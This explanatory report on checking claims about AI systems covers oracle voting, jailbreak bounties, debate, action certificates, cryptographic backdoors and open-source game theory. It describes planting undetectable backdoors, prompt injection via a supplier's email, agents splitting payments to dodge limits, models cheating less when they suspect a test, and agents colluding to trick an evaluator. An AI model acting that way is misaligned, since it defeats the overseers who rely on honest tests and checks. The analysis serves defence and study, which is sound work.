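Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750, which a challenger has to match. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the rest of the process. An unchallenged outcome becomes final after two hours to two days. A dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's token, which takes two to four days. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked, and UMA slashes the stakes of "incorrect" voters, which in practice means those who disagreed with the winning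 side, because UMA has no other standard of correctness.

Most proposed outcomes are never disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket and 1,604 disputes. Many disputes are also easy to settle. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended with the verdict that the proposal had come too early. But the number of disputes is growing. Polymarket had more than 1,150 in 2026 by mid-May, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026).

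The vote can fail even when the facts are clear. In March 2025, Polymarket's users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a minerals deal before April. Liu and colleagues say that public evidence showed no such agreement, yet the vote confirmed "yes". ForkLog reported that one large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes. Polymarket refused refunds and the result stood (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). Since UMA requires 65% for a decision, this holder could not have won alone. Other voters may have agreed or sided with the expected winner to avoid a penalty.

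In other disputes, people agreed on what had happened but not on what the question's wording meant. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters decided that this was not a suit. UMA's co-founder rejected accusations of manipulation. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, and the outcome of a $345 million market depended on whether it met the condition of a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another market was on whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by the end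 of May 2026. It did, but announced the sale only after the deadline.

The voters often have an interest in the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings from blockchain data. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. A voter with a bet may still vote honestly. One prominent community member, who admitted to voting on his own bets, argued that people without bets know too little to judge.

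Voters can also place bets after a dispute begins. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found trading within 24 hours of the first dispute in 2,347 of 2,358 disputed markets. If shares in the outcome that looks likely to lose cost two cents each, $20,000 buys a million of them, which pay $1 million if voters choose that outcome. Few markets have that many shares for sale at that price, but the example shows why a $750 bond offers little protection.

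Liu and colleagues propose a voting system that takes the possible gain from manipulation into account, which Operator's condition does not. If manipulating a vote could bring in $6.5 million and it takes 65% of the stake to win, voters must put at least $10 million at risk before the vote can go ahead. An attacker who controls enough stake to win then has at least $6.5 million to lose. They applied this to 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions and found 24 for which all the stake available at UMA would have been too little. For 99% of the others, rewards of about $120 per question would have attracted enough voters, if checking the facts cost each voter $1 on average.

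In this system, a higher authority reviews votes on appeal and imposes the penalty. It can take the stakes of people who voted for a wrong outcome and use the money to compensate users, but it does not reverse the result. Users therefore have to trust it to recognise wrong outcomes. Liu and colleagues also limit their guarantee to questions with one correct answer. Disputes like the one over Zelenskyy's suit may not have one, which would leave no basis for penalising anyone.

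Better wording can prevent some of these disputes, but it's hard to predict which claims will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This makes it harder to admit only tractable tasks, because a claim that looks clear may become contentious as events develop. Polymarket also adds clarifications while markets are running. In 83% of the 1,711 cases that Nechepurenko could match, a clarification came after someone had created the request for a ruling but before anyone had proposed an outcome. If a developer could clarify the word "prohibited" in this way, it could exclude the weakness that a challenger had just found.

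AI models might replace some of the voters. Wen and colleagues had five models search the web for evidence on 259 disputes, using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases. This measures how well it predicted UMA's rulings rather than how often it was right, since agreeing with a manipulated vote would also count as a success.

Claims about AI safety would be harder for token holders to judge than most Polymarket questions. Deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes expertise, and nobody should publish the evidence for thousands of anonymous voters. A favourable ruling may also be worth far more to a developer than the cost of influencing the vote. A small panel of named experts with declared interests would suit such claims better, although everyone would have to trust its members.

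### Bounties

AI companies already pay outsiders to refute claims about their models, without requiring them to put up a stake. They offer bounties for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

Anthropic ran two such challenges for filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this version of the filters blocked too many harmless requests. In February 2025, the company opened a challenge against a more practical version of the filters to the public for about a week, with eight levels. Of 339 participants, four passed all the levels, one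 of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

These results roughly indicate the cost of refuting a safety claim. Anthropic estimated that participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours on it. At $50 an hour, that is $185,000, or about $46,000 for each participant who passed all the levels. In Operator's terms, this estimates *F*/*P*, the amount that the bond has to exceed. The prizes were worth less than a third of the participants' time, so many people probably took part out of curiosity or for recognition. A system that relies only on profit-seeking challengers would have had to offer more.

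Since participants risk only their time, people with skill but no money can join. But they also lose no money by sending weak or false reports, which the company has to sort through. The company also writes the rules, judges the entries and pays the rewards, so it can reject a valid report or interpret its own rules narrowly. An independent panel could judge the entries instead, with the prize money locked away in advance. The company's financial loss would still be limited to the prize, which may be tiny compared with what it earns from the model.

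Secrecy is hard to avoid when a challenge could spread dangerous methods, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It admitted only selected applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement. A company can partly make up for the secrecy by reporting how many people took part, how long they tried and how many succeeded, because an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence if few people tried.

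### Solvers more capable than their challengers

Shi and Joo expect their protocol to work better as AI improves, with *F* falling towards zero and *P* rising towards one. But their forecast treats *P* as the probability of detecting an error, whereas in the condition it is the probability that an error exists. If better AI also makes solvers' errors rarer, the *P* in the condition falls. For example, if the cost of a challenge drops from $50 to 50 cents while the error rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the bond still has to exceed $5,000.

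The forecast is plausible for honest mistakes by solvers no more capable than their challengers. A challenger that can run thousands of tests for a few dollars will find many errors that human reviewers would miss. The forecast also holds for some tasks where the solver is far more capable, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a challenger can test whether a program sorts a list correctly without being able to write the program.

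A challenge game fails when a solver can create errors that no challenger recognises. A very capable solver could write software with a deliberate flaw that looks like ordinary code to every reviewer. Exposing the flaw would then be practically impossible, and no bond would help. A challenger might also find the flaw but be unable to explain it to the adjudicators, who must understand the evidence to rule on it. And if AI makes convincing false challenges easier to write, adjudicators will have to deal with more of them.

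In AI safety research, debate is a method for helping a weak judge decide between stronger parties. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Every claim has an opponent from the start, so no bond is needed to attract a challenger. In theory, the judge can settle questions far too complex to work out alone, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point that the judge can check. This resembles the search for a single disputed step in refereed delegation.

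Experiments give some support to the idea. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply with quotations that the system verified. Such quotations are less help to a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning.

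A dishonest debater can also split a false argument into so many steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw, even though everyone knows there must be one. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this with a debate in which one side breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The second side only needs estimates that its opponent cannot show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. The proof requires that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. It also requires the honest side to have computing power comparable to its opponent's, so it does not cover a solver that is far more capable than every challenger. Using a second copy of the solver as the challenger would make the two sides equal, but only if the copy tries to win.

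## From correct computation to good behaviour

Suppose a bank is thinking of letting an AI agent pay its suppliers. The developer might argue as follows:

1. The agent's answers come from model M.
2. M passed the tests T.
3. Therefore M will behave well on new inputs.

Proofs of inference can establish the first statement for any given answer, and proofs of test scores can establish the second. Neither can establish the conclusion, because it is about computations that nobody has run yet. When a new request arrives, the bank can get a proof that M answered it, but the proof would be just as valid if the answer were harmful.

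Tests can support the conclusion statistically. If M fails on a share *ε* of inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A model that passes all *n* therefore has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent passes all of n independent, representative tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is about 3% for 100 tests and three in a million for a million tests. At a failure rate of 3%, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day gets about 300 of them wrong. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) applies the same formula to checks that re-run an agent's past work to see whether its declared model produced it.

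The formula assumes the tests are a random sample of the inputs the agent will receive. That is false if a fraudster writes invoices to mislead the agent, or if M behaves differently on tests than on real work.

### Certificates for single actions

It is easier to prove that one action obeys one written rule. Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that agents attach such a proof to an action before it takes effect. The receiving system, such as a bank's payment software, would reject the action if the proof fails.

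A compiler first turns the rule into a formula whose value is 0 if the action obeys the rule and positive if it doesn't:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* + *B*, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "*A* or *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A comparison such as "at most 1,000" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

Take the rule that no transfer above $1,000 may go to an unapproved payee. In other words, every transfer must be for at most $1,000 or go to an approved payee. If the approved payees have the account numbers 12 and 47, the formula for a transfer to account *p* is

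*L* × (*p* − 12)² × (*p* − 47)²

where *L* is 0 for amounts up to $1,000 and 1 for larger ones.

| Transfer | Value of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to account 47 | 1 × 35² × 0² = 0 | valid |
| $900 to account 50 | 0 × 38² × 3² = 0 | valid |
| $1,500 to account 50 | 1 × 38² × 3² = 12,996 | invalid |

The agent then proves that the value is 0. Many proof systems use finite fields, where nonzero squares can add up to 0. Modulo 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 0, so the value could be 0 even if two rules were broken. Gabbay presents the formulas as a simplified version and lists proof systems for ordinary whole numbers among the candidates for a real version.

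If the bank's software has access to the amount and the list of payees, it can apply the rule itself and needs no proof. Certificates are more useful when some of the data are secret. A regulator could check that every large transfer went to a payee on a committed list without learning who the bank's suppliers are. The proof covers only the rule, not the model's calculations, so it should require far less computation than a proof of inference, and the method works for any kind of agent. Gabbay has not yet measured how much computation the proof requires, and a practical implementation is still under development.

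### Permissions, records and replay

A certificate is no help if the agent can make payments without submitting them for checking. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among four components. The planner, an AI model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses them, an effector carries them out, and a recorder logs everything. The design treats the planner as untrusted because an attacker could take control of it, for example by hiding instructions in a supplier's email.

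For each run, the system keeps a contract that sets out what the agent may do, a signed trace of events, and a replay context with the software versions, random seeds and captured inputs. A checking program issues a certificate only if the run meets five conditions:

1. It started with a signed permission under a contract that was in force.
2. The gateway approved every action with lasting effects, and each stayed within its permitted scope.
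3. No action with lasting effects followed from a refused one.
4. Each record has a valid signature and contains the hash of the record before it.
5. The recorded settings and inputs match the replay context.

In a prototype on one machine, these checks added only about 2.7 milliseconds per run. The prototype rejected all 10,000 runs that bypassed the gateway and all 10,000 with altered traces. Rhodes and Kang say these results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it is secure against someone who can forge signatures.

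They also prove a limit on the chance that a run passes the checks but violates one of the system's guarantees. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, it is at most

*ε*tc + *ε*dep + *ε*clock

Better cryptography cannot reduce the chances that an action is missing from the trace, that the run depended on an undeclared input, or that the recorder's clock ran backwards. For example, if someone leaks the password to a bank account the system uses, a thief can make payments outside the system while the trace still looks perfect. Rhodes and Kang therefore require that only the effector, the component that carries out actions, hold such credentials, and that it record each action before carrying it out.

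The proof also assumes that the signing keys of the gateway and recorder are safe. The operator would normally run both components, and an operator with both keys can produce a flawless record of a run that never happened. The design therefore suits a company supervising its own agents, but outsiders who distrust the company would need an independent party to hold one of the keys. The company could also publish a hash of each record immediately, but this would prevent only later changes, not false entries.

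An agent may also acquire new abilities after it is approved. In Zhou's example, an agent approved for writing and testing code later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under Zhou's scheme, the agent's certificate contains a hash of its list of tools, and the agent loses access when the list changes. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so a supplier could change what a tool does without invalidating the certificate.

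### Ten transfers of $900

Suppose the bank's agent now has to prove that no transfer above $1,000 goes to an unapproved payee. It sends ten transfers of $900 to account 50, which is unapproved. Every certificate is valid, yet the account has received $9,000. The cryptography worked, but the rule covered only single transfers, and the bank cared about the total.

The bank therefore adds a cumulative limit of $1,000 per unapproved payee over 30 days, so the proof now has to account for earlier transfers. Gabbay shows how to prove step-by-step calculations, using 2² = 4 as an example. The agent supplies a table with 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each entry after the first points to the one it builds on. A running total could work the same way, with each transfer pointing to the previous total and adding its own amount. The second transfer of $900 would bring the total to $1,800, so the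 agent could not produce a valid certificate for it.

But the agent can still send $900 to each of ten accounts, which may all belong to the same person. The bank could limit total payments to all unapproved payees, but this would block legitimate first payments to several new suppliers. Even then, an approved supplier could send a false invoice for $50,000, and the agent could pay it with a valid certificate.

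Running totals also cause trouble when several agents pay from the same account. Two agents may both start from a total of zero and each prove that its own $900 payment stays within the limit, even if the two payments together exceed it. To prevent this, the system must put all payments in order and tie each proof to the latest total. Rhodes and Kang require such an order within one contract, but they leave for future work the case where separate contracts share a resource.

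An agent may get around a payment limit without being dishonest. If it has to pay a $9,000 bill and the system blocks a single transfer of that amount, it may split the payment simply to finish its task. AI models sometimes exploit loopholes in their instructions, which researchers call specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models did so slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied widely.

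After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The company argues that one must also ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" That question is hard to turn into a formula. The bank could instead have a second AI model judge each sequence and demand a proof that this model approved it, but it would then have to trust the second model to judge new cases correctly, which is the same kind of problem it had with the first.

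A proof is therefore useful only to the extent that its specification captures what people need. Gabbay writes that the gap between a formal rule and what people need from it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone".

### Claims that something never happens

Some universal claims can be guaranteed for a system even if they can't be guaranteed for the model inside it. If every payment has to pass through the gateway, and the gateway refuses transfers without a valid certificate, the system will never send more than $1,000 to an unapproved payee in one transfer, whatever the model tries to do. This works only for conduct that can be checked with a formula, and there is no such formula for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

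Without such a formula, people have to rely on the model itself. A claim that it never gives such help covers every possible input. The claim suits bonded challenges because one counterexample refutes it. However, no realistic number of tests can confirm it, since a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10^4,600 possible inputs of 1,024 tokens.

Zhou bases a more general limit on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. But the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A fixed model with a limited input length has only finitely many inputs, so someone with unlimited time could try them all, but large language models have too many for this to be practical.

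### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A dishonest developer can use a secret password to hide a counterexample from testers, and cryptography offers stronger ways to hide one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

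One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision, and otherwise the model decides as usual.

Someone who can only send queries to the model would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the backdoor affects. This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The backdoor is also harder to copy than a secret password, because seeing signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

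Someone with access to the weights may notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. But without the secret key, they still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, a simpler type of model with one hidden layer. The developer normally draws this layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest developer instead draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every hidden value, which reverses the decision.

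Detecting this pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as a basis for post-quantum cryptography. The backdoor is easy to copy, though, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Even a proof of correct training would not reveal the second backdoor, because the developer used the prescribed algorithm and data and manipulated only the random numbers. Publishing a hash of the initial weights would not help, since it doesn't show how the developer chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several remedies, including letting the customer supply the random numbers or generating them jointly. In a simple joint method, the developer commits to a secret random number, the customer announces another, and the developer opens the commitment. The two numbers together determine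 all the random choices in training. Because the commitment is binding and hiding, neither side can adapt its number to the other's.

These remedies work when a customer specifies the training procedure and only needs someone to run it. They are much less useful when the developer also designs the model and the procedure, as the large AI companies do.

The result for hidden weights does not directly apply to language models, which have many layers and learn by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. But other researchers have since built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies these circuits as backdoors that even someone with the weights cannot trigger without the secret.

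Kaneko also proves that an attacker cannot get this kind of protection by tampering only with the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model the secret rule for triggering the backdoor, a defender can learn the rule in the same way. The defender needs access to the model's weights and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at around 50%, the level of chance.

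This helps a developer worried about outsiders contaminating its training data. It offers much less protection against the developer itself, which can write a backdoor directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of triggers, and a careful attacker may never reveal any.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

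They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo some large *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. The program almost never has to add *x* and *y* directly, so a wrong answer for that pair has almost no effect. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99% of the time.

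A similar method can protect a machine learning model. The user runs the model on random-looking inputs that are mathematically related to the real one and works out the answer from the outputs, without needing the weights. An attacker can alter the model's outputs on only a small share of inputs without noticeably reducing its accuracy, so most of the outputs the user receives will be unaltered.

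But the correct answers must have a known structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Loan risk might roughly fit such a formula. Nobody knows of a comparable formula for whether a language model's reply is appropriate. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, may help find backdoors that are less carefully hidden.

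### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in tests without anyone having planted a backdoor. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

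Cryptography cannot stop a model from behaving differently when its input looks like a test. A developer can commit to the model before anyone writes the test, prove that the model produced every answer, and deploy the same weights. The score is then genuine, but it may not reflect how the model behaves on other inputs.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.
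- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could solve by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment, and its author calls the findings very tentative.
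- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or whether it makes the behaviour better or worse.

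Auditors can partly avoid the problem by picking real requests at random after the model has answered them, instead of writing tests. A proof of inference can then confirm that the committed model gave the selected answers. But someone still has to judge the answers, customers have to let auditors read their requests, and the audit can find harmful answers only after the model has given them.

### What narrow claims can still prevent

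Proving narrow claims can still deter a lot of ordinary misconduct. A reseller that passes off a small open model as GPT-5 to save money has no use for an elaborate backdoor, and a proof of inference for a publicly known commitment would stop the substitution. If a developer that exaggerates its test scores had to prove them, it would need to raise the real scores, and that takes more effort than publishing a false number.

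A narrow rule can also limit the damage when it fails to prevent misconduct. Suppose the bank's agent may send a total of at most $1,000 to unapproved payees over 30 days. Someone who takes control of the agent can then steal no more than $1,000 in that period through such payments. Even under the original rule for single transfers, a thief must split $9,000 into at least nine payments, and a reviewer is more likely to notice nine payments to an unknown account than one.

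Narrow rules are less effective against someone who could gain a great deal from a single act and can spend months looking for a gap. A highly capable AI agent could search for gaps much faster than a person, so its rules must cover more cases and need regular review.

Operators also have to describe their certificates accurately. If the bank tells customers only that its agent is "verified", they may assume that all its payments are safe. Publishing the exact rule lets them see that ten transfers of $900 would be allowed.

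## How external checks differ from constraints built into the AI

The bank could also build limits into the AI system itself. Such internal structural mechanisms take several forms:

- The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment without a connection to the payment network. It can draft payments but not send them.
- The developer trains the model to turn down suspicious payments. Some developers describe the conduct they want in a written constitution and use that document in training.
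- A monitor reads the model's activations while it works and raises an alarm if they resemble those from known misconduct.
- A readable program makes the agent's decisions, so a supplier's agent can see in advance how it will respond.

A sandbox surrounds the model without changing it, but it is still part of the system the operator builds. The payment gateway is a borderline case because it belongs to the bank's system but checks proofs as an outside verifier would.

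### Five questions

| Mechanism | What does it hold fixed? | Who can check it? | Does it act before or after the harm? | Does it work with no enforcer present? | What must an adversary defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | One computation by a committed model | Anyone with the proof and the input | Before, if people wait for the proof | No, someone has to reject bad proofs | The cryptography, or the rule's wording |
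| Stake | Money the provider can lose | Anyone can see the deposit, but an auditor has to find the violation | After, though the threat may deter earlier | No | The audits, or the deterrent itself if the gain is large enough |
| Challenge game | A public claim and a reward for refuting it | Any challenger who can find an error, then a judge | Before, if people wait for the challenge window to close | No | The challengers or the judges |
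| Sandbox | The actions available to the agent | People who can inspect the system | Before | Yes, while the isolation holds | The isolation, or whoever can lift it |
| Trained disposition | A tendency, but no exact behaviour | Anyone can read a published constitution, but only tests reveal the tendency | Before | Yes, if the tendency carries over to new situations | The training, for example with a jailbreak |
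| Activation monitor | A scoring rule and an alarm threshold | People with access to the activations | Before, if an alarm blocks the action | Only if the block is automatic | The monitor's blind spots, or its off switch |
| Readable code | The rule by which the agent decides | Anyone who can read the code and confirm that it is running | Before | Yes | The reader's understanding, or the link between the code shown and the code running |

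Who enforces a constraint matters most if a system leaves its operator's control. Suppose a thief copies the agent's weights and runs them on another computer. The bank's auditors never see this copy, so the stake has no effect on it. The sandbox and the monitor stay on the operator's side. Only the trained disposition is copied with the weights, and the thief may be able to remove it with further training.

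While the agent stays at the bank, the sandbox works whatever the agent is trying to do. But it also prevents useful work, because someone else has to send payments if the agent cannot.

Internal mechanisms are generally harder for outsiders to check than external ones. A supplier can verify a proof on a laptop but cannot see whether the bank has switched on its monitor. The main exception is agents whose code others can read, and game theorists have studied what such agents can achieve.

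### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used values, a player gets these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Two ordinary players who want as many points as possible therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

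The result can change if each player instead submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. *CliqueBot*, a program from Tennenholtz's 2004 work, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each. A player who switches to another program faces a CliqueBot that defects, and gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This works in a single game without a judge or a penalty, although two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

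CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

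Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can also prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement.

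Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

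### Why neural networks fit this poorly

The code that runs a neural network is short and readable, but it consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. The network's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the network is disposed to cooperate.

Two copies of a network could still use CliqueBot's method by comparing hashes of their weights and prompts. But then a small program around the network would decide whether to cooperate, regardless of the network's own dispositions. DupocBot's method is harder to transfer, because the obvious way to find out what a network will answer is to run it, and if each network runs the other before deciding, neither finishes.

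Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by having language models write Python programs that play games on the models' behalf. The other side can read and test the program, but not the model's reasons for writing it. This works for decisions that fit into a short program, such as when to accept a price, but much less well for judging whether an invoice looks forged.

Agents that read each other's code also need proof that the code they read is the code that is running. Otherwise an agent could show a copy of CliqueBot, run a program that always defects, and take 5 points while its honest partner gets none. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that program equilibrium also has problems when someone can change the code after the inspection. An attestation from trusted hardware can link the inspected code to the running program, as long as the hardware's owner can't tamper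 with it.

Schlegel and Sun also use trusted hardware to make a promise to forget binding, which is a commitment in the game-theory sense. A buyer usually wants to see information before paying for it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. A human buyer cannot prove that they have forgotten what they saw, but an AI agent could inspect the information inside the protected machine, which would delete the information if the buyer declined to pay.

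Making agents readable to each other can also do harm. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that receive only partial information about each other, and found that more information led to more cooperation. If two agents are supposed to check each other, as in a debate or a challenge game, such cooperation would be collusion against the people relying on the check. A designer may therefore want outsiders to be able to read both agents while the agents learn as little as possible about each other.

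### Governing agents whose values are unknown

Some researchers think incentives and institutions can govern AI agents even if nobody knows what the agents value. People already trade with strangers whose motives they don't know, because contracts, courts and reputations discourage cheating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, contracts, hardware and delegation to a trusted third party as ways for AI agents to make credible commitments. Proposals for "agent infrastructure" would add shared systems outside the agents, such as identities that link each agent to a responsible person.

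Sun and colleagues see evidence for this approach in blockchains, where decentralised commitment devices already coordinate trading programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake. These devices use cryptography instead of a single trusted enforcer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that training agents to be generous is often the wrong solution. An agent that negotiates contracts should not settle for an even split when its client could get a better deal, so cooperation has to come from terms that benefit both sides.

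Blockchains also show how such devices fail. Whoever decides the order of transactions can profit from it, and traders call this profit maximal extractable value. If an agent's order to buy a token is visible before it takes effect, someone else can buy first and sell to the agent at a higher price. The agent then loses money even though the program carries out every transaction as written. Sun and colleagues therefore want researchers to test cooperation between AI systems under realistic incentives.

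The main objection to relying on incentives is that a penalty works only on someone who cares about it and cannot escape it. Penalising the operator usually solves this problem, but not when the AI is a stolen copy with no accountable operator.

Duclaux and colleagues point to incidents, reported by OpenAI and the evaluator METR, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, so threatening to end their runs would probably not have deterred them. But if they were pursuing a shared goal, a penalty that set back that goal might have worked.

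In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that the VCG auction, a well-known incentive scheme, fails for language models. Winners in a VCG auction pay for the loss they cause other bidders, which for a single item is the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding their true value. Guo argues that this stops being true when a model's preferences change with its prompt. However, the proof gives the payment the wrong sign. If a rival bids $6, Guo's formula pays the winner $6 instead of charging $6, which would encourage any bidder to exaggerate. Under the standard rule, a model still does best by bidding the value that its current prompt gives it. The remaining risk is that the prompt does not reflect what the model's owner wants.

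Others hold that AI systems need both external and internal constraints, since each covers cases the other misses. The hard part is deciding which should handle each risk. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that a rule in the wrong place is a design failure even if it runs correctly. At a bank, for example, a payment limit belongs in the payment gateway, which can enforce it exactly. Recognising a forged invoice takes judgement, so it depends more on the model's training, with a monitor as backup.

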